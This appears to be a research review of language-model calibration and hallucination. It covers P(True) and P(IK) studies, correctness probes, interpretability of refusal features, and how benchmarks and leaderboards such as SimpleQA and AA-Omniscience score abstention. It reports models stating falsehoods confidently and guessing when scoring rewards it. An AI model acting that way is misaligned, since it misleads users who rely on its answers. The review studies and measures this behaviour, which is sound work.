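In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They had each model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True).

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for most answers. With 20 examples it was fairly well calibrated, though the examples helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. The models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing five of their own attempts at the question, especially when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than average, and this advantage grew with model size.

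One result suggests that a model's bias against rejecting answers begins before post-training. When researchers replaced the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, although it had never been rewarded for guessing.

The second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It is estimated from the question alone, whereas P(True) also requires an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model to estimate P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the log loss was lowest at a prediction of two thirds. Because they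 trained the whole model along with the new output, P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than it registered beforehand.

The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although training had included no such articles.

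The table shows how well P(IK) carried over to other tasks. The numbers are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, and they measure how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Leng and colleagues used the same measure for stated confidence.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
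| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred to new tasks less well than separation did. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly too low on other tasks, and on the passages it was low for every question. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions well but its values were off, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks.

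### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, so P(IK) might only measure difficulty. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

| Which model was right | Number of questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
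|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher score to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points. In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's results equally well (both 0.863). P(IK) therefore depends partly on the particular model, but much of the information in it would apply to any model of similar ability.

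### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the list at a chosen layer and token, and record whether each answer was right. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict from these lists whether an answer was right, without retraining the model itself.

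*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives the usual form of a linear probe:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot r + b) ,$$

where $r$ is the model's list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Suppose $r$ had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training had settled on the weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a 62% chance that the answer is correct. The study trains its probes on 90% of a question set and tests them on the other 10%. Researchers often try every layer and several tokens, and the best of many probes can look good by luck. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) guards against this by running only the selected probe on the test questions, and only once.

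If a probe can use a model's internal activity to predict which held-back questions the model answers correctly, that activity correlates with correctness. But the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies correctness, such as how famous the person in the question is. If the probe also works on a different kind of question, it doesn't depend on quirks of the first set, though fame could still explain both results.

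Neither test shows that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as adding a multiple of $w$ to $r$ and checking whether the output changes. This can show that a signal can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does if the change to $r$ has to be much larger than any that occurs naturally.

### Predicting success before the answer

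Early studies found that a model's representation of a question carries information about whether the model will answer correctly. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong. Its probes' accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers and then stayed high, which suggests that the difference appears only after some computation. Its task was easier, though, because it left out questions with mixed results. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), Gottesman and Geva trained a probe on the model's representation of a name alone. It estimated how accurately the model would answer questions about that person or thing.

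*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its probes read the models' activity after the question but before the first token of the answer. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on several other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the confidence the models stated in words. The models' activity therefore contained information about likely errors that their stated confidence did not convey.

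Some of it did affect their replies. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", these replies were strongly correlated with the probe's score.

A model's success is harder to predict from the question when the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports a separation of only 0.64 for a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its high reasoning setting. A small neural network reading the same activity reached 0.76, so some of the information was in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Without extended reasoning, the neural network had little or no advantage. The weaker linear signal fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that reasoning harms calibration because a model often can't predict where its reasoning will lead.

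*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines activity after the reasoning has begun. It uses multiple-choice questions and Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The researchers trained a probe to predict which option the model would eventually choose. In 155 cases where the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's eventual choice only 17.4% of the time.

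Another test in the same study makes it doubtful that the model had the right answer and then wrote a different one. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, and the probe matched each answer to its own option only 54% of the time, about as often as chance. The probe had probably learned which option the model usually chooses for a question, which is the correct option when the model usually gets that question right.

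The study also compared probes for correctness with a baseline that used only the words written so far. After excluding 15 answers in an unexpected format, adding the model's activity improved the score by 0.131 overall. Between attempts at the same question, the improvement was only 0.044, too small to distinguish from zero. As with P(IK), most of the signal was about the question rather than whether a particular attempt would succeed.

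### A refusal that is active by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a pathway by which a signal leads a model to answer or abstain, which a probe can't show. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They followed the connections between the features active for a given prompt, then changed those features in the original model to test the result.

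The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation what sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the conversation, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation with a user activated this group, so declining to answer appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball".

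The interventions mostly supported this account. When the question was about Batkin, activating the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When it was about Jordan, suppressing them sometimes made the model give replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

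The same pathway may explain some confident errors. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features for Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer. Apparently, recognising his name had led the model to answer even though it couldn't recall a paper he had written.

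Lindsey and colleagues present these examples as selected successes. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the study shows that such a mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of that model's errors it causes.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in open models with a more systematic method. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. For each component, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names.

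Some components responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown names, whether the name belonged to a player, a film, a city or a song. The "unknown" component was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The components that best separated known from unknown names across all four types were in the middle layers. "Unknown" components were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

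Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, then changed them in the chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names of each type. In the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost every time, while strengthening the "known" one made refusals slightly rarer. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" component sharply reduced refusals. This last test is especially informative because it only removes a component, whereas strengthening one added a change about twice as large as the model's whole activity at that point. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

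The components also affected how the model retrieved facts. Certain parts of the network normally attend to a name and copy facts about it to the place where the answer begins. They attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" component made them attend less even to known ones.

The signal had much less influence on answers to questions about the model's own knowledge. The smaller model leaned towards "Yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, even for unknown names. Changing the components moved the answer only slightly in the expected direction.

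Ferrando and colleagues also looked for internal differences between right and wrong answers on questions that a Gemma chat model answered rather than declined. One component, measured just before the answer, separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model's internal state therefore contained some information about likely errors even when it answered.

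### The signal before and after post-training

Post-training could make a model overconfident by damaging the internal signal or by changing how the model acts on it. Results from Gemma support the second explanation, since components found in the base model still control refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training used an existing mechanism.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the two stages directly. They gave models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked them to label each "TRUE" or "FALSE". Using a method by Marks and Tegmark, they averaged the model's activity over the true statements and subtracted the average over the false ones. The difference is a direction that can serve as the weights of a probe. They computed it separately for the base model Llama 3.1 8B,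 a version with imitation training only, and Instruct, the fully post-trained version.

The table compares two probes applied to Instruct, one from Instruct and one from the base model. For each row, the researchers found the direction using only the other five topics. The last two columns show how far adding or subtracting the direction pushed Instruct towards the opposite verdict, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete certainty in the opposite verdict).

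| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Reversal, own direction | Reversal, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

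The base model's direction worked about as well as Instruct's own for both reading and changing Instruct's verdicts. Results were similar for the imitation-trained version and for a Mistral model. But post-training substantially changed the direction that controls refusals of harmful requests, and the base model's version of that direction had almost no effect on Instruct.

Du and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference in confidence between the base and post-trained models. Because a single temperature adjustment can largely repair a preference-trained model's calibration, they examined "entropy neurons", which act much like a temperature setting by making all of a model's predictions more or less concentrated. They found largely the same entropy neurons in both models, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference. But they compared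 the neurons' weights and not their activity, so post-training could still have changed how strongly these neurons respond.

The statements in these tests were short, unambiguous and not generated by the model. Recognising that Seattle isn't in France is easier than recognising an error in its own answer to an obscure question, so post-training could preserve the truth direction but lose the signal for such errors. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Tülu 3 abstained less after that stage, and training probes for answer correctness on its checkpoints would show whether the signal also weakened or the model only stopped acting on it.

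### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Recall and truth usually go together, because a model that recalls nothing about a person will probably guess wrong. But a model can also use a real association to give a false answer, for example when it draws on Barack Obama's connection to Chicago and answers that he was born there.

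The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions based on facts in the Wikidata database. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the answer begins, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

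They then trained probes to separate right answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives the separation for Llama, along with two measures that don't require a probe.

| What the method reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
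| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A detector can score well overall despite this weakness. Because 84% of Llama's errors in this dataset were unassociated, a detector that recognised all of those and did no better than chance on associated errors would have an overall separation of 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92.

Associated errors are more common for subjects that people often ask about. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up almost a third of all errors. The Karpathy answer looks like an associated error, since it makes a plausible but false link to a recognised name.

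The sorting method sharpens the contrast. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average right answer did, so the researchers selected the errors that most resembled recall. They acknowledge that this makes the attention results partly circular, though associated errors also resembled right answers in measurements not used for the sorting. The best probe still scored 0.69 on associated errors, too low to rely on but well above chance.

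Du and colleagues' probes reached 95% on statements about cities, but this may not answer the criticism, because the probes could be detecting the association between a city and a country. A model can be equally familiar with Paris and Seattle, so familiarity with the city alone can't separate true statements from false ones. But Paris and France often appear together in text, while Seattle and France seldom do. Negated statements would help to distinguish association from truth, because "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the familiar pair but is false. Du and colleagues built such statements for another experiment but didn't include them in the six topics of their probe test.

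The overlap between right answers and associated errors also doesn't prove that the model was overconfident. Right answers made up 71% of the two groups combined. If the model had given every answer in both groups a probability of 0.71, it would have been perfectly calibrated over them, even though its probabilities wouldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Cheang and colleagues didn't test calibration, or methods such as P(True) that ask a model to judge its answer afterwards.

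Their last experiment tested how this difference affects training a model to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, keeping its answers, and 1,000 it had answered wrongly, replacing its answers with refusals. When all the errors were unassociated, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions where it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so among questions where it recalled something about the subject, it refused no more often when its answer had been wrong than when it had been right. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

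## How released models and benchmarks behave

Outsiders can count a commercial model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and read the rules of the tests on which developers compete. They can rarely examine the model's internal activity or learn which rewards its developer used.

### How ten influential tests score "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests behind four well-known leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests and share three of them. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test.

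| Test | Leaderboard | What the model does | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Answers multiple-choice questions | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Writes text to precise instructions | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Solves olympiad mathematics problems | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Replies to real users' requests | Some |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5, MuSR | Open LLM | Solves reasoning and mathematics problems | None |
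| SWE-bench | Its own | Repairs faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Answers expert-level questions | None |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing. Language models grade the replies on a ten-point scale. Under the rubric, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" fits the lower description, so a partly invented answer could score two points more, whereas an accuracy test would give both 0. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording, and in practice the graders may score a well-explained abstention higher.

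Some of the hundreds of evaluations in HELM as a whole have "I don't know" as a right answer. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to pick who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But a question like this tests whether the model can detect that the text lacks the answer, not whether it can detect gaps in what it learned in training.

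The ten tests matter because developers and analysts report scores on them. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* covered six of the ten.

### What calibration error leaves out

Humanity's Last Exam also records models' stated confidence and reports a calibration error. When Kalai and colleagues wrote, every reported accuracy on its 2,500 questions was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. For example, a model that answered 20% of the questions correctly and stated 95% confidence each time would have a calibration error of 75%.

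The test's creators describe its calibration error as a loose indicator of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. It could also answer every question correctly with 0% confidence and have an error of 100%.

The example of the model that is always wrong does not fit well with the paper's own definition of hallucination, which covers only falsehoods stated with confidence. A less extreme example works better. If a model claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is zero, yet one answer in five is a falsehood that it presented as probably true. Working out how many false statements a user will see also requires the model's accuracy and how often it declines to answer.

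### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on it, so their figures differ from those OpenAI published in 2025. They first asked the questions without mentioning a scoring rule. Then they asked again, telling the models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

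| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini answers 4.6 more questions per 100 correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also answers 56.0 more incorrectly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the scores per 100 questions are $16.0 - 20.8L$ for GPT-5-mini and $20.6 - 76.8L$ for o4-mini. The two scores are equal at $L = 4.6/56.0$, or about 0.08. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who would give up one right answer to avoid 12 wrong ones.

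When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy too. It could already answer at least as many questions correctly, but the usual scoring had not shown this.

The two GPT-5-mini rows also indicate how well the model chose which questions to decline. By default, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it had to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, as one would expect if it acts on some internal signal of how likely its answers are to be right.

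It still answered too readily for many purposes. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its default replies score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini's score −56.2, both lower than a program that always printed "I don't know" would score.

### A trial of open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the scoring rule would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

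The method was a consistency check. The model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two replies agreed. The user got the first reply if they did, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The researchers ran the trial both without stating the scoring rule and with the rule added to each question. The stated rules gave credit of 0, 50%, 75% or 90% for abstaining, which favours the same choices as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. The table gives the average scores for the two lowest penalties.

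| Model | Unstated rule, penalty 0 | Unstated rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, penalty 0 | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
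| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the rule was not stated, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points. If one of the two replies is right and the other wrong, a model without the check scores half a point on average, while a model with it abstains and scores nothing.

With a penalty of 1, the score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two unstated columns is the error rate. The check cut the error rate from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 avoided about four errors for each right answer it lost, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still judge it worse.

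With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. But abstaining is pointless at penalty 0, so there Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two replies. The gains of one or two points at that penalty come from choosing between answers, so they don't show that a model can abstain when its answers conflict and still become more accurate. The trial supports the weaker claim that a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to use a method that can adapt to the stated rule.

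Stating the penalty also helped, even without a check. Grok 4's score at penalty 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the check achieved when the penalty was unstated. Claude Opus 4.5, which declined about a third of the questions by default, gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess. This shrank the accuracy gap between it and GPT-5 from 12 points to 4. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge was therefore a difference in willingness to guess.

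Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% sure. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough.

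Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used default settings, didn't adjust for cost and picked the check for its simplicity, so the table doesn't reliably show which of the four models is best. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI at the time, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. Other groups can check the result cheaply, because the code is public and the whole experiment cost less than $2,800. The researchers did not train any model on the rubrics, so we don't yet know whether developers would respond to such scores as they predict.

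### What AA-Omniscience counts as hallucination

Some evaluators already subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks published with the model. The net score gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, built a larger test on the same rule. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

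The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}} .$$

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong. Three invented models, each asked 100 questions, illustrate this.

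| Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 81 |

The model in the last row has by far the highest hallucination rate, but most users would want it. In an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate can be easier for a small model to achieve. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that has no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to work out whether it is enough.

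The rate is still useful alongside accuracy because it estimates what a model does when it lacks the right answer. However, partial answers don't count against a model, so it can lower its rate by being vague.

### Scores from late 2025 to November 2026

When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Since then, the most accurate model has usually not had the lowest hallucination rate. In another edition, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

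In October 2026 the company revised the question set. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology page, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, removed 600 that it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

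The table shows two leading models from each version. The figures for the original version come from VentureBeat. The shares of wrong answers, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures. The shares may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Version | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
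| Original | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% | 10 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the original version while answering about two in five questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader at the start of November 2026, answered about one in twenty wrongly. That is a large drop between two generations of one developer's models, and easier questions are unlikely to explain it, since the easiest had been removed.

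Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on version 1.1, but it rarely declines to answer. It ranks ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy, but a penalty of a little over half a point per error reverses their order. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, between those of the other two. Its accuracy is at most 66%, so it answers at most about 18% of the questions wrongly.

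Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family as Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, and with so few errors, it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. It leaves many questions unanswered because of its caution or its narrower knowledge.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra isn't in the top three on any of these measures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on the original version was 51% at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was four points higher. If Sol had answered half of the questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from 46% of all questions to about 23%.

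OpenAI's models did not improve steadily, however. VentureBeat had earlier reported a rate of 51% for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, so Astra returned to a level they had reached before Sol. The comparison is rough because the effort settings differ.

Developers may train on the questions of any public test. When version 1.1 launched, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers had had little chance to train on the newly public questions by then, so the small difference is less reassuring than it seems.

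### A leaderboard that penalises errors

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number, now includes hallucinations in its score. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for the hallucination rate. Version 5.0.1, current in late November, uses 10% and 5%.

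To see how this affects the incentive to guess, suppose a model has answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and now answers one of the 25 it had left blank. If the new answer is right, the index gains 0.10 points from accuracy but loses 0.05, because the 25 errors are now divided by 49 wrong or unanswered questions instead of 50. If the answer is wrong, the index loses 0.10. Answering therefore raises the expected index only when the chance of being right is above about two thirds, the same threshold as when a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 2.

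In general, the threshold for a large set of questions is

$$\frac{1}{3 - 2a - h} ,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ its hallucination rate. It depends on the model, which is an odd property for a scoring rule. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is about 0.58. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is about 1, so replacing one of its abstentions with a right answer would hardly change its index at all. The equal weights of version 4.0 were stricter. Under them, the model in the example would have had a threshold of 1, so the later change made guessing more attractive.

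Kalai and colleagues had asked for error penalties in the main evaluations, and this prominent index is a partial example. A developer can raise a model's score by several tenths of a point by cutting its hallucination rate by ten percentage points. If the September index still gave the hallucination rate its June weight of 4%, Astra's lower rate accounted for about 1.6 points of its 6-point lead over Sol.

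The other 85% of the index mostly scores success or failure. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a task counts only if every test passes. In HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, models state their confidence, but the index uses only the accuracy of their answers. In AutomationBench-AA, where models operate simulated business software, a model scores 0 if it breaks something it should have left alone. That is no lower than the score for declining the task, since a model that did nothing would complete none of the objectives. In AA-Briefcase, which sets long office projects, the instructions allow an agent to abandon an impossible task, but not one that is merely hard.

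Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This removes the reward for a polished but partly invented document, but doesn't make inventing something worse than handing in nothing.

Counting hallucinations in the index didn't immediately make models more careful. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a hallucination rate of 92%, after version 4.0 had already started counting them. Sol's developers may have prioritised other scores, or may not have tuned it to this index at all.

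### Why these comparisons can't identify a training signal

OpenAI could have improved Astra by introducing a reward for abstaining, adding examples of abstention to the imitation data, correcting a reward model's bias against hedging, or picking a more cautious version from several candidates. All of these would lower the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis measures only the result, so its measurements can't show what OpenAI changed.

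Different default instructions could also be enough, since GPT-5-mini went from declining most SimpleQA questions to answering nearly all of them when told to guess.

Knowledge also varies between models and affects the hallucination rate in ways that are hard to predict. A model with more knowledge has fewer failures, but those that remain may concern subjects it has only partly learned, where Cheang and colleagues found that errors look most like real recall. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4's accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. This is plausible, though accuracy has many other causes.

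Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that readers can't tell from a difference in index scores which design choice caused it. Besides the model's architecture, he says, scores may depend on its training data, post-training, tool use, reasoning settings and the computation it uses while answering. Scores from different versions of the index may also differ because the tests changed.

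Developers could narrow down the causes by running AA-Omniscience on a model after each stage of training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their own abstention test on Tülu 3. If abstention dropped after one stage, developers would know when the change happened, though not whether the reward caused it.
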